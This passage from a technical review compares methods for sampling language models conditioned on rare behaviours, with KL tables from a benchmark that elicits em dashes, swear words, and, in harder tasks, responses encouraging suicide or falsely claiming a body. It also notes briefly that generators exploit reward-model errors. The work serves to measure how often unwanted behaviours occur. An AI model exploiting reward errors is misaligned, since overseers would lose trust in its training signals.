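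When the sampler generates more than one text in parallel, it outputs one of them, chosen according to its weight. The gap is then an upper bound on the sum of the two KLs for that output, because it also includes differences in the discarded texts. With two texts, the bounds in the same example are 1.124 and 1.306, so the two KLs add up to at most 0.182. The actual sum is 0.110. This upper bound is especially useful for sequential Monte Carlo, because nobody can compute the probability that it outputs a particular text.

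Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on stories from a model with 33 million parameters. Each story had to be toxic with a probability above 99%, according to a classifier. Finding one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Simple importance sampling from the base model generally found no such story, so its lower bound was useless. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned values and the base model as its proposal eventually gave tight bounds. Using the learned values to guide the sampling of each token gave equally tight bounds with far fewer parallel texts, and resampling then made little difference.

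### PPO, DPG and guided decoding in both directions

With log Z known this precisely, Zhao and colleagues could measure both KL divergences on three tasks, for samplers whose output probabilities they could compute. In the toxicity task, the potential was the classifier's probability that a story is toxic, so partly toxic stories also counted. In the sentiment task, the potential was the probability that a product review has one star. In the infilling task, the sampler had to write 15 tokens that lead into 10 given tokens, and the potential was the base model's probability of those 10 tokens.

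Four of the six samplers used guided decoding, with a single pass and no resampling. They differed only in how they learned the values:

- Contrastive learning increases the values of prefixes from target texts and decreases those of prefixes that the current values favour.
- The method from reinforcement learning makes each value agree with the average one token later.
- SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish target prefixes from base prefixes.
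- FUDGE predicts from a prefix whether the finished text will have the property.

The table gives the reverse KL first and the forward KL second, in nats.

| Sampler | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Guided, reinforcement learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| Guided, SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
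| Guided, FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

On toxicity, PPO had the lowest reverse KL, the divergence it minimises, but a higher forward KL than DPG. This is the expected pattern, though it is mild. PPO's forward KL was 1.32 nats, so any set of texts with 50% probability under the target has at least 1.8% under PPO. This rules out a collapse to one or two sentences like the one Khalifa and colleagues saw. The smoother potential may have helped, because PPO could improve stories gradually instead of relying on rare successes. On sentiment, PPO had higher forward and reverse KL than DPG, though its results varied widely between runs.

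The largest difference was in infilling, where PPO's forward KL was almost three times DPG's. The loss function may not be the only reason, because DPG trained on exact samples from the target while PPO learned only from its own output. Exact samples are easy to get in this task. If the base model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target defined by the last ten. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not.

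### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Local masking is biased, and it can also be slow because it may have to check a constraint against more than 100,000 possible tokens at every step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its sampler draws a token from the base model and checks only that token. If the constraint forbids the token, the sampler removes it from the candidates and draws again. The first allowed token has exactly the same distribution as under masking, and finding it usually takes two or three checks.

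Masking leaves out a factor z at each step, the total base probability of the allowed tokens. Multiplying a text's weight by z at every step corrects the bias. In the 17-string grammar, z is 1/2 at four of the five steps for 00000 and 1 at every step for the other strings. The weight of 00000 is therefore 1/16, which cancels its 16-fold excess.

Computing z exactly would require checking every token again. The sampler estimates it by continuing to draw until it finds a second allowed token, which may be the same as the first. If n is the total number of rejected tokens and ψ is the total probability of those it rejected before the first allowed token, then

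estimate of z = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

Suppose one token is forbidden and has probability 0.4. The sampler draws two allowed tokens in a row with probability 0.36, in which case its estimate of z is 1. It rejects the forbidden token between the two allowed ones with probability 0.24, and the estimate is 1/2. It rejects the forbidden token first with probability 0.4, and the estimate is 0.6/2 = 0.3. The average estimate is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6, which is the true value of z. Unbiased estimates are enough for sequential Monte Carlo to approach the filtered distribution as the number of parallel texts grows.

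Lipkin and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks. The corrected version used five parallel texts. The table gives accuracy for every task except molecules, where the score measures how drug-like the output is.

| Task | Base model | Local masking (fast version) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Stating a planning goal | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 |
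| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

On text patterns, the fast version took 0.13 seconds per text and full masking took 6.91. But the paper does not report the distance from the filtered distribution, and accuracy is a poor substitute for it. The correction brought no gain on molecules and text patterns, where the checker allows a prefix only if some valid completion exists. Masking can still distort the proportions of valid texts there, as it does in the 17-string grammar. The gains came in the tasks where masking can reach a dead end, and sequential Monte Carlo can drop texts that reach one. Measuring the distance should be feasible for many of the text patterns, because the base model alone matches the pattern 57% of the time on average, so rejection sampling would quickly give exact samples.

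The method is best suited to constraints that a text can violate early, such as a ban on words of more than five letters. Requiring a word is harder, because no token is forbidden until there is barely room left for the word. In the 30-token task that requires "amazing", the chance that any of five parallel texts would use the word before being forced to is only about 1%. Nearly every output would therefore end with "amazing", unlike the exact samples. The weights would correct this only with hundreds of parallel texts or more.

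### From a word to a graded reward

A generator can learn to exploit errors in a reward model trained on human preferences. Word constraints cannot reproduce this problem, because a string search is never wrong about whether a word is present. Kim and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the filter itself, so a bad filter would still let bad texts through.

A graded reward also makes the target harder to sample and Z harder to estimate. Rejection sampling requires an upper bound on the potential, which for exp(r/β) means knowing the highest possible reward. Even with a bound, a steep potential can make acceptance too rare. When Zhao and colleagues raised the toxicity classifier's probability to the tenth power, they had no exact samples. A story that the classifier gives a toxicity probability of 0.5 would be accepted about once in 1,000 draws, and one with a probability of 0.1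 once in ten billion.

For the estimate of Z, suppose that the rewards of base samples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The relative error of the estimate from N base samples is then

√((exp(s²/β²) − 1) / N).

By this measure, a word that appears in one text in 1,000 is as hard as a reward with s = 2.6β. At s = 5β, an error of 3% would require about 7 × 10¹³ samples instead of a million. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a standard deviation of 0.005 gives s = 5β.

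The failure would also be harder to notice with a graded reward. If a word is required and no sample contains it, the estimate of Z is zero and obviously wrong. With a graded reward, every sample adds something to the average, so the estimate can look stable even though none of the samples are among the texts that hold most of the target's probability.

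## Evidence on transfer to open-ended generation

A finding from a small task could carry over to ordinary text in three ways. A sampler could fail in the same way, and one clear case in a real model is enough to support that claim. The methods could rank in the same order, which requires testing the same methods on both kinds of task. Their errors could also be about as large, which requires measuring distances from the target distribution on both.

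### A benchmark of rare behaviours

The most complete comparison on a real model is *PosteriorBench*. Its base model is Qwen3.5-0.8B answering a fixed prompt, and its targets are filtered distributions for seven behaviours that stand in for unwanted ones: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, a mention of goblins, a swear word, a phrase like "it's not X, it's Y", and the same word three times in a row. A simple text search detects each behaviour, and a response that shows the behaviour counts as a hit.

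Xun and colleagues paired each of these behaviours with 20 prompts from real users, which gave 140 pairs. In 108 of them, at least 500 of the 50 million responses to the prompt showed the behaviour. For each behaviour, they made tasks from the rarest, the median and the most common of these 108 pairs, 21 tasks in all. Z ranges from about 10%, for a Chinese character in an answer about a Tokyo tower's mascot, to one in 100,000, for a mention of ChatGPT in a wrestling story.

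A method may draw responses from the model, but the only feedback is whether each one is a hit. The sampler it builds must produce hits at least 10% of the time, use at most two model runs per response, and be able to calculate the probability of any response. Xun and colleagues discard the misses and measure both KLs between the sampler's hits and the target, using 250 held-out exact samples for the forward KL and up to 128 of the sampler's hits for the reverse KL. A sampler that falls short of the 10% requirement gets the score of a program that always returns one fixed hit, which has a forward KL of 50 (the cap) and usually a large reverse KL.

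Six of the methods train a model:

- Supervised fine-tuning draws responses from the base model and trains on the hits.
- GFlowNet training teaches the model to generate each hit with probability proportional to its base probability.
- Contrastive twist learning is guided decoding with the contrastive values of Zhao and colleagues, without resampling.
- GDC is the method Khalifa and colleagues used for word constraints.
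- KL-DPG and JS-DPG train on the model's own samples. KL-DPG minimises forward KL, and JS-DPG minimises a symmetric divergence.

The others leave the model's weights unchanged. They use a fixed instruction, choose among many system prompts written by another model, mix several of these prompts, or add a steering vector to the model's activations.

The table gives forward KL and then reverse KL, in nats, for one run on each of four tasks. Each training method had its largest budget, and the chosen prompt came from 1,024 candidates.

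| Method | Em dash (2.5%) | Goblin (0.011%) | ChatGPT (0.0051%) | Swear word (0.0018%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 6.7 / 6.6 |
| GFlowNet training | 2.0 / 1.4 | 7.8 / 4.2 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 7.8 / 2.7 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 2.2 / 1.9 | 8.5 / 7.8 | 23.7 / 3.9 | 11.0 / 7.0 |
| GDC | 2.1 / 2.7 | 28.9 / 29.1 | 38.0 / 36.5 | 49.8 / 59.6 |
| KL-DPG | 6.9 / 8.2 | below 10% hits | 48.2 / 59.1 | below 10% hits |
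| Chosen prompt | 11.2 / 16.0 | 8.3 / 11.2 | 18.2 / 8.6 | 20.8 / 18.7 |
| Fixed instruction | 10.6 / 12.0 | 10.1 / 18.2 | 22.0 / 25.6 | 19.8 / 23.8 |
| Steering | 10.3 / 10.7 | below 10% hits | below 10% hits | 48.6 / 46.5 |

Compute is measured in model runs, where generating a response, scoring it and training on it each count as one run. The methods that leave the model unchanged improved little beyond 100,000 runs. Supervised fine-tuning overtook them only after about a million runs. Of four million runs, about three million are used to generate responses, which yields only about 30 hits on the rarest task.

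The fine-tuned models still learned more than the training texts themselves. As a control, Xun and colleagues scored a sampler that only repeats those texts. Its forward KL was 50 on every task because none of the held-out samples appeared in the training texts. The fine-tuned models had lower forward and reverse KL than this sampler on every task.

### Which rankings held

No training method from earlier work beat supervised fine-tuning at the same budget, except GFlowNet training at its largest budget, where its average reverse KL was lower by less than one standard error.

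The order was the same on the motif task. Distillation, which is also fine-tuning on accepted samples, had a lower forward KL than DPG there, but by at most about 0.3 nats. In the table, GDC, the method most similar to that version of DPG, trails fine-tuning by 1.7 nats for em dashes and by 27 nats for goblins.

However, Kim and colleagues found that DPG did better than fine-tuning with Gemma-2B and the word "amazing". Rarity alone does not explain the different result. "Amazing" appeared in 0.23% of that model's texts, and em dashes are about ten times as common in the em dash task, yet KL-DPG still did much worse than fine-tuning there. Training settings may explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning on Kim and colleagues' samples soon stopped improving, whereas Xun and colleagues changed only the last four of 24 layers, which may have limited overfitting. Xun and colleagues also gave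 fine-tuning the best settings from a search, while the earlier methods kept their published settings unless an alternative was significantly better.

The information a method receives also matters. On the toxicity task of Zhao and colleagues, where the classifier's probability could reward partial progress, contrastive guided decoding and DPG came about equally close to the target. In *PosteriorBench*, by contrast, a method that learns from its own samples gets no useful signal until its first hit. At about 500,000 runs, the earlier methods failed only on tasks with a frequency below 1%, and mostly on those below 0.01%.

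The rule for choosing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, also affected the results. KL-DPG's final checkpoint missed the required 10% hit rate on 11 of 12 tasks. With Xun and colleagues' rule, which looks for a checkpoint that meets the requirement and has a low estimated reverse KL, KL-DPG missed it on four. When they lowered the required hit rate to 1%, fine-tuning's average forward KL fell from 10.0 to 4.6 and its reverse KL from 17.2 to 7.4, but fine-tuning still ranked first.

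Comparisons with larger models suggest that some rankings depend more on the behaviour than on the model. For Chinese characters, steering had a lower reverse KL than the fixed instruction on all three models tested. For "it's not X, it's Y", the instruction was better on both models tested.

| Model | Steering, Chinese character | Fixed instruction, Chinese character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.9 | 23.9 |
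| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.8 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 37.5 | 88.2 |

These figures come from a single prompt. They also show an order that held while the size of the error more than tripled.

The benchmark cannot test the ranking that matters most for the proofs, because it includes neither VGB nor sequential Monte Carlo with resampling. Its rules exclude both methods because the output's probability is hard to calculate and they usually need far more than two runs per response. On the bracket task, VGB took about 23 times as many steps as guided decoding.

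Samples could still be compared, since Xun and colleagues released all one billion responses with their labels. The em dash task alone, listed in the table, has about 1.2 million exact samples. One could compare, for instance, how often the dash appears in the first ten tokens.

### Failures that appear again

A high success rate was misleading here, as it was for the sampler that always outputs 111. For the em dash task, the system prompt that Xun and colleagues chose for having the most hits had a 99% hit rate, but its KLs were 23.0 and 32.9. The prompt asks for dashes around section headings, so the responses follow a template the base model rarely uses. The fine-tuned model had a hit rate of only 18%, but its KLs were 0.4 and 0.3.

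The formula for regret provides a better way to choose prompts without any exact samples. For a candidate sampler q with hit rate h,

log h + average over its hits of log(p0(x)/q(x)) = log Z − reverse KL.

Z is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest score has the lowest reverse KL. Selecting prompts by estimates of this score, adjusted for candidates with few hits, gave better prompts than selecting by hit rate. This held for all 108 pairs taken together, for the larger models, and in two harder tasks with a language model as judge.

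Samplers can also miss parts of the target in open-ended generation, as they do on the synthetic tasks. On the ChatGPT task, contrastive twist learning had a reverse KL of 3.9 but a forward KL of 23.7, so its output was fairly plausible but left out much of what the base model would write. A sampler that reproduced only 2% of the target's probability, in the right proportions, would also have a reverse KL of 3.9. Drawing each response from one of up to 16 prompts, instead of always using the best prompt, reduced forward KL and left reverse KL about the same.

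### Python tests and sentences without "e"

Rohatgi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B to compare VGB with guided decoding on two tasks. In the first, the model had to write a test for a Python function that appends an item to a list. They trained a small value network on the model's responses to 50,000 prompts and used the true checker for finished texts of 32 tokens.

The network's input was the average of the language model's internal states over all tokens so far. The inputs for two candidate 20th tokens therefore differ in only one of the 20 states being averaged. This could make the estimates react late, as in the lag example, although the experiment does not test that explanation.

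Rohatgi and colleagues drew 1,000 correct tests from each sampler and compared them with 1,000 exact samples. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for guided decoding, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. The two samplers did not differ clearly in the types of objects in the lists or in the share of distinct lists (37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for guided decoding). The exact samples were more diverse than either.

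Sampling noise makes the first result hard to interpret. If the error is the sum of absolute differences between counts, and five list lengths are equally common, two sets of 1,000 exact samples would differ by about 71 on average. VGB's output could then have nearly the right lengths, or the test could be too noisy to show whether it does. Comparing two sets of exact samples would settle this.

The second task asks for a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without the letter "e". The base model managed this in 6 of 10,000 attempts. There is no trained value network. The estimate is αᵏ for a text without an "e" and with k tokens still to write, and 0 for a text that contains one. All allowed next tokens have the same estimated value, so guided decoding is simply local masking. For VGB, α controls the erasing. If the allowed next tokens have total base probability z, VGB erases the last token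 with probability

α / (z + α).

With α = 0.1, the probability that VGB backtracks is 10% when z is 0.9 but 67% when z is 0.05. VGB therefore tends to backtrack from a half-written word that the model would most likely continue with an "e". Masking has to complete the word without the "e", which probably explains "hamburgars" in the paper's example of masked output.

For a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probability per token. Masking's lower coherence is what one would expect from the grammar experiments, and VGB reduces the problem. But neither score measures distance from the target, and a sampler that always returned the same fluent sentence could do well on both. At a success rate of 6 in 10,000, a thousand exact samples would take about 1.7 million attempts, far fewer than *PosteriorBench*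 made for each of its prompts.

### A prediction tested on toy and real models

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, took a different route. They derived a prediction from the formula for the target and tested it first on synthetic language and reward models, then on openly available models trained on human preferences. The logarithm of a text's target probability is log p0(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Over a large sample from the target, its average approaches minus the target's entropy. Therefore

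average log p0 + average reward/β ≈ log Z − entropy.

The right-hand side is constant, so samples with a higher average reward should have a lower average probability under the base model. The sample does not have to be very large. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average over 1,000 texts has at most a 10% chance of differing from the true mean by more than 1 nat. Tan and colleagues report this trade-off in both the synthetic and the real models.

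This result provides little evidence about whether the trained models match their targets. As Tan and colleagues note, any trained model q is the exact target of some implicit reward, which equals β · log(q(x)/p0(x)) plus a constant. With that reward, even a collapsed model satisfies the relation. Using an independent reward model makes the test more demanding, but the test still checks only averages.

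Tan and colleagues' results on sampling rules bear more directly on local masking. Nucleus sampling removes the least likely next tokens and renormalises the rest at every step, which creates the same kind of bias as local masking. They corrected it with a Metropolis–Hastings chain that proposes whole texts, as the restart chain for grammars does. On real models, the uncorrected version was close enough to the corrected one to control the trade-off.

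The bias can be small here because the rule removes little probability at each step. If it removes at most 5% per step, renormalisation can change the relative probabilities of two 50-token texts by a factor of at most 13. In the 17-string grammar, where the rule removes more probability, the same mechanism causes a factor of 16 in only five tokens.

### How large the errors are

The small tasks did not reliably indicate how large errors are in real models. In the a/b/c example, a 10% error in the values causes a reverse KL of 0.11 nats over 100 tokens. In the table, contrastive twist learning has reverse KLs of 1.9 to 7.8 over at most 50 tokens. But the 10% was an arbitrary choice in a hand-made example, not an estimate of the error in trained values.

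The forward KL helps determine how many draws a sampler needs to estimate Z, which here is the frequency of the behaviour. The estimate is the average importance weight of the draws. Under mild conditions, the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate is about exp(forward KL) divided by the hit rate. By this formula, the fine-tuned model needs about 5,000 draws on the swear-word task in the table, compared with about 56,000 for ordinary sampling. The fixed instruction would need more than three billion, making it far worse than ordinary sampling for this purpose, even though 11% of its responses are hits.

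Xun and colleagues made these estimates with 960 draws per sampler. The best prompt methods were off by 3 to 4.5 nats on average, a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning with the largest budget was off by 1.4 nats, a factor of about four. Letting the original model influence or take over part of each response reduced the error to 1.2 nats. Most of the poor samplers gave estimates that were too low, so a tester who relied on one would tend to underestimate how common a dangerous behaviour is.

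### The case against transfer

Results from small tasks may not transfer because ordinary responses are much longer than the strings in those tasks, so the same error per token adds up to a larger KL. The two harder tasks in *PosteriorBench* allow responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Two language models judge whether the response sincerely encourages suicide (0.022% of responses) or falsely claims to have a physical body (0.086%).

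Every method had higher KLs there than on the main benchmark. Fine-tuning met the 10% requirement only after it had overfitted its training texts, which it went through 814 times in the suicide task. With a 1% requirement, fine-tuning had the lowest reverse KL on both tasks and the lowest forward KL on the second task. The larger errors support the objection, but the ranking of the methods depended at least as much on the scoring rule. The behaviours also differ from those in the main benchmark, so length may not be the only cause of the larger errors.

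Another objection is that exact tasks deliberately leave out the errors found in learned rewards. If a reward model overrates a bad text, a better sampler will produce that text more often, but this does not undermine what small tasks show about samplers. However, a rougher reward could also make sampling harder, and a reward that simply checks for a swear word does not test that.

A third objection is that many texts express the same answer. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and can phrase each in 1,000 equally likely ways. A sampler that gives both answers equally often but always phrases each the same way has a total variation from the target of 0.999 over texts and zero over answers. Grouping texts can reduce the total variation or either KL but never increase it, so a large distance over texts may matter little to a user, while any error in the distribution over groups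 implies an error in the distribution over texts. The Python task groups texts by list length, and the samplers differed much less clearly on that measure than they did in KL on the a/b/c task.

Xun and colleagues acknowledge that KL is a coarse measure. They found a rank correlation of 0.90 between forward KL and the error in the estimated frequencies. The correlation does not resolve that concern, because the frequency estimates depend on the same ratios of text probabilities as KL does.

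The remaining objection is that the errors in trained values may differ from those constructed by hand in the proofs. Contrastive twist learning shows that guided decoding with learned values can be far from its target in a real model, but not whether small errors built up along the text or the values were badly wrong from the start. Measuring the error at each position, or running VGB with the same values, would help distinguish these two explanations.

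The usual reply is that a sampler that fails on an easy, known target cannot be correct in general. This is true for claims of exactness, which a single counterexample refutes. MuCoLa and COLD miss a target over a few binary tokens, so nobody can rely on them to converge to the target for a vocabulary of 100,000. Local masking and best-of-n fail in the same sense.

The reply does not show that such a sampler is useless, since nucleus sampling has the same bias as masking and still controlled the trade-off well enough. Success on an easy target also does not guarantee success on a harder one. DPG came close to its target on the motif task, but its descendants KL-DPG and JS-DPG often failed to reach a 10% hit rate on rare behaviours. A small task can therefore refute a general guarantee, but passing it is only a first requirement.

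### Measuring distance without listing texts

Total variation is an average over sampled texts, so one can estimate it for long texts without listing every possible text, provided that both distributions assign a computable probability to any text. Every term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error for n texts is at most 1/(2√n), regardless of text length or vocabulary size. With 2,500 texts, the standard error is at most 0.01, and the estimate requires 2,500 generations and one scoring pass per text. The method works directly for two ordinary language models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning.

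A reward-tilted target also requires the normalizing constant Z. An estimate of Z that is 3% too high changes the result by at most 0.03, but estimating Z that closely can take most of the computation. For a behaviour that occurs in one of 100,000 responses, it takes about 110 million responses from the base model. Scoring a few thousand texts takes almost no computation by comparison.

*PosteriorBench* already records the probabilities needed to estimate the total variation distance between q and the target without further model runs. Averaging max(0, 1 − q(x)/target(x)) over its 250 exact samples would estimate this distance with a standard error of at most about 0.03, plus the errors in Z and in the sampler's hit rate.

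The result may be weak evidence about long texts. In the a/b/c example, an error of 0.001 nats per token brings the total variation to 0.98 at 10,000 tokens. At that length, almost every sampler would score close to 1, so total variation could no longer rank them. Comparing only the first 50 tokens would avoid this for two ordinary language models, but for a tilted target the probability of a prefix depends on the value function. Total variation also still cannot be computed for random walks and sequential Monte Carlo, although exact samples provide lower bounds.
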